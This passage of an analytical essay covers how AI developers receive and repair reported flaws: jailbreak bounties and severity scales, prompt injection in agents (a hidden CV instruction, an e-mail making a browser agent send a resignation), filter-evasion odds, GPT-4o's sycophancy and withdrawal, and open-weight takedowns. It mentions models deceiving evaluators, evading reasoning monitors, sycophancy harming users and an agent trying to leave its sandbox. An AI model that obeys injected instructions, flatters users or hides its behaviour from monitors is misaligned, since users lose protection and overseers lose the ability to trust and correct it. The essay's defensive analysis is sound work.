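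Google excludes jailbreaks from the reward programme described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A more principled reason for doing so is its view that jailbreaks need long-term work, and evidence that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite supports this view. Research by one of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A developer with hundreds of jailbreaks needs a better defence more than a separate repair for each one.

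If repair is slow, that is an argument against paying for each jailbreak or setting a 30-day deadline, but not against finding out how the jailbreak works. Google's feedback buttons are poor at collecting that information. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal form explaining why the content is unlawful. Neither option has room to describe a method that works across many questions, and Google doesn't guarantee to act on either.

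The public safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March covers only some flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope except in OpenAI's private campaigns. OpenAI may also pay for unlisted flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so an unlisted flaw that nobody knows how to fix would not qualify, even if it is harmful.

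### The open cyber channel and a common scale

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is the main exception to the secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that people who find jailbreaks can publish them once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, but are not paid. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic announced the channel when the US government lifted its restrictions on the model, and said the episode had shown that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

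With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
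- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

Graders add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can later raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, grading stops at CJS-0.

The level can be raised if no near-term mitigation exists. This handles such flaws better than OpenAI's public bounty, which counts the lack of a discrete remedy against a report. A developer has more reason to know about a dangerous flaw that it can't fix soon, since it may need to restrict the model in the meantime.

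A jailbreak's grade on the scale can fall to zero as other tools catch up with the jailbroken model, even if the developer has repaired nothing. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious hole in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the hole. This is sensible as a measure of danger, but it means that falling grades would be poor evidence of repair.

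In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a similar framework for all developers, Kumari reports in *Explained*. It scores four similar qualities from zero to three. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Both scales are for cyberattacks, so they don't help with biological jailbreaks, where the secrecy is greatest.

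Even with a common scale, someone has to decide who grades each flaw. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic and the government would still have had to agree on whether other public models could find the same bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want people who find flaws to have the right to appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leaders could overrule the expert, but published statistics would include those decisions.

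### Fear of lawsuits and shutdowns

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect, partly because of a 2024 warning from legal scholars, that some reports go unanswered because companies fear lawsuits. They also mention that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and later retreated from its support. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report is also risky in court, since the finder keeps a copy of the e-mail.

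California's lawsuit is the better example because the attorney general uses OpenAI's own reports against it. Other developers' lawyers have presumably noticed, and lawsuits may make companies less candid. But OpenAI's reports covered roughly three times as many incidents as it had made public, so an authority that can demand answers may still end up knowing more than the public does.

The Fable order also gives developers a reason to fear shutdowns. If Laseter is right, a company in that position should become more guarded. Anthropic instead opened its least secretive channel. But it had a strong commercial reason to look trustworthy at the time, and nobody knows how it would treat a jailbreak the government had not heard about. This single case is therefore imperfect evidence against Laseter's argument.

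### What aviation does differently

US aviation rules are meant to remove the fear of punishment for reporting safety problems. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will generally not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided the violation was inadvertent, they reported it within ten days, and they had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

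The arrangement has two features that AI incident reporting lacks. The body that receives reports cannot punish anyone, and the immunity is too narrow for a pilot to use it to excuse a crash. Applied to AI, the same rule might protect a company that reports an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox, but not one whose agents have broken into another firm. California could therefore still have sued over the Hugging Face incident under such a rule.

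Confidential reporting has drawbacks, though. A voluntary system can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows what share of events people report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Removing the company's name also removes most of the public pressure that seems to have worked on facial-analysis software and in mines. The company would also be hard to conceal, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas thousands of pilots might have misread the same runway sign. A useful report also has to identify the model so that its developer can act.

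Public reporting keeps pressure on companies and lets outsiders check whether they have kept their promises. But companies are somewhat less candid when their reports are public, and public reporting is a bad way to handle a working jailbreak. The data can also be hard to use. Dixon and Frase note that the two main public databases of AI incidents classify harm so differently that they are difficult to combine.

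Dixon and Frase would therefore combine several kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents to an outside body, usually a government agency. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report other incidents, and the public and journalists would have their own channel. An independent board would investigate the worst cases, as in transport, where investigators' findings on root causes are used to improve safety measures. This would cover more than any one channel, but Dixon and Frase were writing in 2024 about harm that had already happened. A jailbreak that nobody has used yet is not an incident, so reporting it would still require something like the clearinghouse.

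The aviation model may help most inside the companies, because it mainly protects individuals, and an individual engineer is often the first to see an agent misbehave. Under this model, an overruled OpenAI employee could report to a neutral body outside the company, rather than only to senior leadership, with a promise that they would not lose their job. The FAA can promise protection because it controls the penalty. Since employers control whether someone is fired, a law would have to back the promise.

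## Repairing a model that its developer still runs

Reporting a flaw helps only if the developer can act on it. The developer of a hosted model largely controls how widely a fix is applied, but making the fix effective is harder. Prompt injection, jailbreaks and bad habits learned in training have all persisted despite developers' attempts to fix them, each for a different reason.

### Prompt injection

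If a recruiter asks a language model to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may well follow that instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C uses this example to explain why the flaw is so hard to fix.

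SQL injection is an older attack on databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. If a carelessly written program pastes what a visitor types into a web page straight into its query, the visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command in advance and leave marked slots for the visitor's text. The database never runs the text in a slot as a command.

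A language model has no such slots. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV reach it as one stream of tokens (short pieces of text), from which it predicts the next token. A developer can put tags around the CV, or train the model to give less weight to commands that appear inside documents. David C says measures like these can make attacks harder. But the tags are also text in the stream, so they can influence the model's prediction but can't guarantee that it ignores commands in the CV. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be completely mitigated.

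Two weeks later, OpenAI published much the same view in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares the problem to scams aimed at people and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, in which an agent can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI wants people to trust that agent, which makes its admission somewhat more credible.

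OpenAI responds by looking for attacks before criminals find them. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. A simulator runs the browser agent against each injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see. The attacking model then revises the injection, several times if necessary. In one attack it found, a malicious e-mail sits in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the e-mail and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent against the newly discovered attacks and gave the new version to every Atlas user.

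So the remedy reached everyone, but OpenAI gave no figures for how often attacks worked before and after. A model that resists the attacks OpenAI's own attacker discovered may still be vulnerable to those it missed. OpenAI was still paying outsiders for working injections in 2026. The training may also have side effects, since OpenAI suspects that training of this kind led an agent to write the e-mail-copying scripts that the company disclosed in November of that year.

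Limiting what an agent can do after an injection has worked is more dependable. David C recommends safeguards written in ordinary code, which work the same however an injection is worded, and passes on a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send e-mail from your account, so an agent reading a stranger's e-mail shouldn't be able to either. Under this rule, the resignation attack fails even if the agent tries to follow the injected instructions.

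The rule would also prevent an e-mail assistant from doing much of what people want it to do. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, one person who proposed such a rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

As a milder safeguard, Atlas asks users to approve certain actions, such as making a purchase or sending an e-mail. This protects only users who read what they approve. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to go through their e-mail and do whatever is necessary.

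Organisations that build on these models can also watch for attacks. An attacker usually has to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed attempts to use a tool may reveal the attack early. Blocking known phrases is much less useful, because attackers can reword them. David C suggests that if an application can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model, though few companies may want to accept that. SQL injection had a complete fix, yet it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults and methods made it rare on websites.

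### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the harm often comes from the answer itself. Taking away a chatbot's tools doesn't help if it can still describe how to make a weapon. The developer wants the model to explain chemistry to students but refuse someone planning an attack, and often has little besides the text of the conversation to tell them apart. The safeguards have to recognise a dangerous request in any wording, language or disguise, and nobody can test every variation.

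Developers train models to refuse such requests and put filters around the models. A filter is often a second model that reads the request or the answer and estimates whether it is dangerous. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can update the filter without retraining the main model. To do this, the developer writes many variations on the reported examples, trains the filter on most of them, and checks that it catches the rest and still lets harmless requests through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave probably mean something like this when they say that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

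Their claim that companies can usually fix a reported jailbreak is plausible, but they don't count successful fixes. They also report that researchers keep finding universal jailbreaks in the most advanced models, including one that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. These two claims are compatible. If outsiders report two new jailbreaks a week and the developer takes half a week to block each one, on average one known jailbreak is open at any time, even though the developer fixes every jailbreak reported. Jailbreaks that nobody reports stay open longer.

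A very good filter can also fail against someone who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for 100 attempts and nearly 100% for 1,000. If a better filter cuts the failure rate tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success.

| Attempts the filter stops | Chance of getting through in 3 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
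| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 3% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.03% | 1% | 9.5% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who sends nearly the same request 100 times will mostly get the same refusal, so the formula overstates their chances, but it understates the chances of someone who learns from each refusal. Organised groups are more likely than curious teenagers to put in the effort to learn this way, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking.

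Account bans make repeated attempts much harder. If the developer closes an account after three blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has a 3% chance of getting through, and would need 34 accounts to make 100 attempts. Attempts are easy to make, but the developer can make accounts harder to get by requiring a payment card or proof of identity. A rate limit alone achieves less, since someone restricted to ten attempts a day can still make 100 in ten days.

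The 3% risk is per attacker, so if 1,000 people each try with a single account, about 30 should get through. Bans are also harder to apply when people use a model through another company's app because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, the developer may not know who those users are.

Innocent users can be banned too. If the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, a user who makes 1,000 requests has about an 8% chance of getting three strikes and losing the account. The developer could let strikes expire at the end of each day. For someone who makes 50 requests a day, daily expiry would cut the risk over the same 1,000 requests to about 0.04%. But a patient attacker could then make two attempts a day indefinitely, so the developer would also have to look for patterns over longer periods.

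For the worst kinds of misuse, one success may be enough to cause serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a design for a pathogen and circulates it widely. Closing the account then doesn't contain the harm, but fixing the safeguard could still stop the next person.

### Habits learned in training

A model can flatter its users or hide its mistakes without anyone attacking it. These are dispositions, meaning tendencies that run through many conversations, and training can produce them by accident. The best-documented case is the flattery of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025.

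OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made the flattery worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

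Some invented scores show how that can happen. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, even though nobody told the model to flatter anyone and neither signal looks unreasonable by itself.

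OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o, but it is hard to remove the flattery without changing anything else. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, attributes both the model's popularity and its potential for harm to its tendency to form emotional connections with people by mirroring and encouraging them. Training out that tendency may also remove the warmth that attracted users.

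Retraining can still achieve a lot. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Researchers at MIT found a significant improvement in its responses to simulated crises. But GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, and it did less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. GPT-5 was also a new model, so these results don't show that anyone can remove the flattery from an existing one.

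Unlearning is a poor fit for flaws like flattery. It is meant to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to grow a dangerous virus, whereas flattery is a way of using whatever the model knows. Zingg and colleagues consider unlearning unreliable even for knowledge. A model may still have the unwanted knowledge if it fails to produce it when a tester asks in many different ways. A stricter test is to train the model briefly on related material. If the model regains the knowledge much faster than a model without it could learn it, the unlearning probably hid the knowledge rather than removing it.

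A simple test for flattery would be to show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments. Before the April update, none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. The results of the tests it did run were generally good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it now calls wrong. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for flattery in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

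Even the right test can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it won't do so in 1,000 test conversations. A tester would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience that spring at 500 million people a week. If each person had one conversation a week, the same rate would produce 50,000 harmful conversations a week.

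Test conversations may also differ from real ones. Adam Raine, a teenager, talked to ChatGPT about suicide before he killed himself in April 2025. After his parents sued OpenAI that August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A model that passes a test of single questions could therefore still fail people who use it for hours every day. Those people seem to matter most, since an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, because unhappy people may use it more.

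Deception raises a further problem because the model may also deceive the tester. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive model might recognise that it was being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ended. Monitoring a model's written reasoning only partly solves this, because a newer model may be better at evading the monitor, as GPT-6.2 Astra was in some of OpenAI's tests.

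Checking real conversations after release avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI did this after it introduced GPT-5 and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure can't show whether GPT-5 made things better, because many of these people may have been ill whatever model they used. If OpenAI had taken the same measurement for similar users of GPT-4o, comparing the two figures would be far more informative than either one alone.

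### Choosing how far to go

Few of these flaws have a complete fix, so developers need a way to choose among partial ones. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) catalogue measures, most of them milder than a shutdown, that a developer can combine and adjust to the level of danger.

Their scheme has five categories: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. They mention rollback as a fallback for customers when a developer takes a model away, not as its own category. Treating rollback as a separate response and merging some of the others gives four responses, in rough order of severity.

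| Response | Measures it can include | OpenAI's use of it with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict users | Ban accounts, admit only approved customers, cap usage | Offered the model only to paying subscribers after August 2025 |
| Restrict functions | Filter answers, cut off tools, forbid high-stakes uses | Closest match: rewrote the system instructions on 27 April 2025 |
| Roll back | Return users to an earlier version | Restored the March version from 28 April 2025 |
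| Withdraw | Stop offering the model, switch it off or delete it | Removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back, and removed it again in February 2026 |

A developer can take several of these steps at once. O'Brien and colleagues imagine evidence that somebody is using a model to design a new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, lets only customers in safety-critical work keep the model, and moves everyone else to an older one until it has dealt with the problem. Restricting users and rolling back the model together contain the danger, but the developer still has to fix the model, check that the fix has caused no new problems, and ideally have outsiders test it before bringing it back.

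Under the framework, developers should also decide in advance what triggers a response and who can order it. Some triggers may have to be automatic, because people can be too slow. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But automatic triggers can also shut off a model that is working properly, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for mild restrictions and a much higher one for a shutdown.

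For decisions that people make, O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers could say that the model felt wrong, but they couldn't stop the release. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns like theirs block a launch even when the measurements look good.

### GPT-4o from release to retirement

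OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users quickly noticed that ChatGPT was praising almost anything. When a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system instructions, a change that could take effect quickly and that reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

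OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days of its first release, which shows how quickly a developer can act while it controls every copy. It then published a fairly detailed explanation of its mistakes. Even so, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that experts saw no easy fix for chatbots that are too eager to please.

The bigger problem, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, was that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version had improved at maths, science and coding. It told the public that the restored version gave more balanced responses, which was presumably true compared with the April update. The rollback therefore reached all of ChatGPT's users but removed only the most recent increase in flattery.

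O'Brien and colleagues had already written that a developer might need to pull earlier versions as well if it was unclear whether going back would solve the problem. A developer can check by running the same tests on every version it might restore. OpenAI had no flattery test ready for release decisions that April, so it could not easily do this.

The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show why OpenAI could not treat flattery as merely annoying, but they don't measure the harm that the rollback failed to prevent. Some began before the rollback, and nobody can tell how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

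In August 2025 OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o entirely with GPT-5, but so many users objected that it soon gave paying subscribers access again. This limited the model to a much smaller group, made up of whoever liked GPT-4o enough to pay for it and select it. That group may have included many of the people most attached to the flattery, whereas an ordinary user restriction keeps out the people most likely to come to harm or cause it. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the model was harming some users but promised that paying adults could keep it for now.

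OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. If they are right, the announcement, which didn't mention harm, left out one of the main reasons for the withdrawal.

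Lawyers suing OpenAI credit their lawsuits for the model's retirement. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge combined 13 cases involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The timing is consistent with the lawyers' claim, but falling use, the reason OpenAI gave, could also explain the retirement. OpenAI had already tried to retire the model in August, when fewer people had sued.

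The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model remains available through the API, which other companies use to build products on it. OpenAI could have ended that access too. A hosted model can therefore stay in use after it is removed from one product because its developer has chosen to keep selling it elsewhere.

### The costs to people who depend on a model

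*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash against GPT-4o's removal. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model's habits, and 27% described emotional attachment, with some posts describing both. One user called losing access without notice "a huge blow to business". The posts came from people upset enough to protest, so the percentages don't apply to users in general.

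The loss was severe for some of them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and that he cried when he heard of the retirement. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, thought that removing it might lead some people to kill themselves. These accounts cannot be weighed precisely against those of the people GPT-4o harmed, but they suggest that a developer should withdraw such a model gradually if the danger allows, and be ready to support the people who lose it. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026 and said it had consulted its well-being council about users who were attached to its models.

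A new model may break a business process that worked with the old one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* gives organisations access to some older models for a limited period while they adapt. This makes sense when a model is merely out of date, but if it is dangerous, the extra time prolongs the danger. In an emergency, customers may get no extra time, as happened when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5.

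O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and customers to prepare together. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict a model, and customers in fields such as healthcare or energy should have another system, or human staff, ready to take over. The developer should contact those customers first. It might also offer refunds or credits, agreed on beforehand so that the expense doesn't discourage it from acting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could pool large losses, as shipowners do. These measures would not keep a customer's service running if its backup relied on a model with the same flaw.

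Developers have their own reasons to delay. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of how users reacted to the switch to GPT-5, argues that users' emotional attachment can lead companies to keep older models in service despite known safety weaknesses. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 fits this argument well. So does an announcement that October by Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The user approval that had helped make GPT-4o flattering now gave OpenAI a reason to undo part of the repair.

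Days before the retirement took effect, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to get around it by making their own substitutes. OpenAI can switch off a substitute that runs on the GPT-4o it still sells through its API, but it can't roll back an open-weight model that someone else has trained to talk like GPT-4o.

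## Models whose copies are out of the developer's reach

To correct an open-weight model, a developer can only publish a new file and ask people to switch, and the old file keeps working. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK government's AI Security Institute, July 2026), once a developer releases weights, it permanently loses most of its ways to respond. It can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, or withdraw the model.

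### Who can still act on a copy

Open release is the most common way to lose control of a copy, but there are others.

| Kind of copy | Why a corrected version doesn't replace it | Who could still act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloaded weights | The file doesn't update itself | The owner; the hosting site, for future downloads |
| Modified descendants | The correction may not fit the changed weights | Whoever modified the model; the site that hosts the result |
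| Stolen weights | A thief has no reason to install a safety update | A cloud provider, if the thief rents computers from one |
| Models built into devices | The device may be offline or too old for updates | The device maker; the user |
| Old versions that customers keep using | Switching may break the customer's product | The company that hosts the model; the customer |

Modified copies of a model are harder to correct than unmodified ones. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records, and the developer then releases corrected weights. The clinic can repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model, or it could subtract the developer's old weights from the new ones and add the difference to its own. But the developer tested the correction only on its own model, and the clinic's training may have changed the parameters that the correction relies on, so the clinic would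 have to test the result itself.

A device maker can sometimes replace copies of a model that the developer can't reach, by including the corrected model in a software update. Developers should tell device makers about flaws early so that they can do this. A cloud provider can close the account of someone running a stolen model, but only if it finds out, and a thief with enough hardware doesn't need a provider.

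### The LAION-5B dataset

Two linked takedowns show what happens to copies in practice. They began with LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published David Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. It found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

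Fortune (2023) reported that the non-profit behind the dataset, also called LAION, took it offline on the eve of the report's release. LAION (2024) later wrote that it had taken down every derivative it knew of and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had heard about the findings from the press only a day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or even months. Earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner, but would not have given it control over other people's copies.

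LAION released a cleaned version of the list eight months later. LAION already had a hash, or short digital fingerprint, for each image on the list. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied hashes of about 16 million known or suspected abuse images, so LAION could look for matches without anyone opening the images. It removed 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably dead by then.

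People who already had the dataset could compare it with the cleaned list and delete any entries missing from it. The comparison might have given them an index of abuse images, but LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries that looked unsafe, so the 2,236 links to those images are hidden among them.

LAION was able to patch its list because it could find the bad entries, remove them and distribute a corrected version. But the patch reached only the holders who chose to apply it, and nobody seems to have counted them. It also did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old list.

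### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thiel praised the cleaned dataset but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version that Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It was still on Hugging Face eight months after Stanford's report, and David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company Runway why. Days later, on 29 August 2024, Runway deleted the model and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining.

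The model remained easy to get:

- On 30 August, a Hugging Face user called dn6 explained how to keep software working without Runway's page. People who had saved the model could carry on using their own copy, and others could point the software to a different one.
- Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive copy whose main file Comfy-Org describes as identical to the one Runway uploaded.
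- In July 2025, a user called aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum for access to the deleted page in order to train the model further. Another user supplied the address of a copy.
- In September 2025, the cloud provider DeepInfra still listed the model. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a version converted to run on Apple devices, was also still available.
- In November 2025, the page of a community copy on Hugging Face showed the figure 2.36 million, apparently its number of downloads.
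- In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* was still online for yet another mirror.

The deletion can't have been much of an obstacle to anyone who wanted the model. But it was a weak test of takedowns, because Runway didn't present it as a safety measure and nobody seems to have seriously tried to remove the copies. Hugging Face could have found and deleted files with the same hash as the original. This would have missed altered copies, since changing even one parameter changes the hash. Comfy-Org, for instance, also offers a converted version that stores the parameters in a different format. Websites also can't delete copies that people have saved on their own computers.

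A stricter ban on another site also failed to take the models it covered out of circulation. Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders short notice. According to 404 Media, users organised to archive the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Notice helps people who depend on a hosted model, as with GPT-4o, but it also gives people time to save a model if they can download it.

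### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer that won't be able to recall a model after release can try to make it safer beforehand. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder filter added a second step for the last stage of training, using a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Running the classifier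 took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then tested the models with questions on subjects such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses, as a safer stand-in for knowledge of weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with about 25% for random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

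The researchers then tried an attack that anyone with the weights could attempt. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined group could run a much longer one.

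Owners can also weaken a safeguard by accident. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not gain any of the knowledge that had been filtered out. This matters for open-weight models because many organisations fine-tune them on their own documents.

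Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue that someone who can search for such passages could read them without the model, so the model would add little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a plan drawn from hundreds of papers, where a capable model might add a great deal.

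The experiment also used small models that the researchers had not trained to act as chatbots or agents. A larger model might work out some of the missing biology from the remaining data. Several leading developers have said they filter their data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

Filtering also suits some flaws better than others. Like unlearning, it doesn't help against flattery. In cybersecurity, a model that never learned how attacks work would be little help to defenders.

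### Training a model to resist changes

Developers have also tried to train models so that later fine-tuning can't restore a dangerous capability. One method, TAR, simulates such fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it required a lot of compute and because, in earlier tests, it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

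The researchers also tried training the model on documents containing false biology, so that an attacker would have to overcome the errors it had learned. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents gave the models enough exposure to the subject to guess better.

Tests of open-weight models released in 2026 show that their safeguards provide little protection in practice. When AISI tested the cyber abilities of two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. British and US government testers later found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder. These results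 suggest that developers are releasing powerful models with safeguards that fail against methods much simpler than tampering. They aren't evidence against tamper-resistant training, because the testers didn't have to tamper with V4-Pro to get past its refusals.

### Releasing a model in stages

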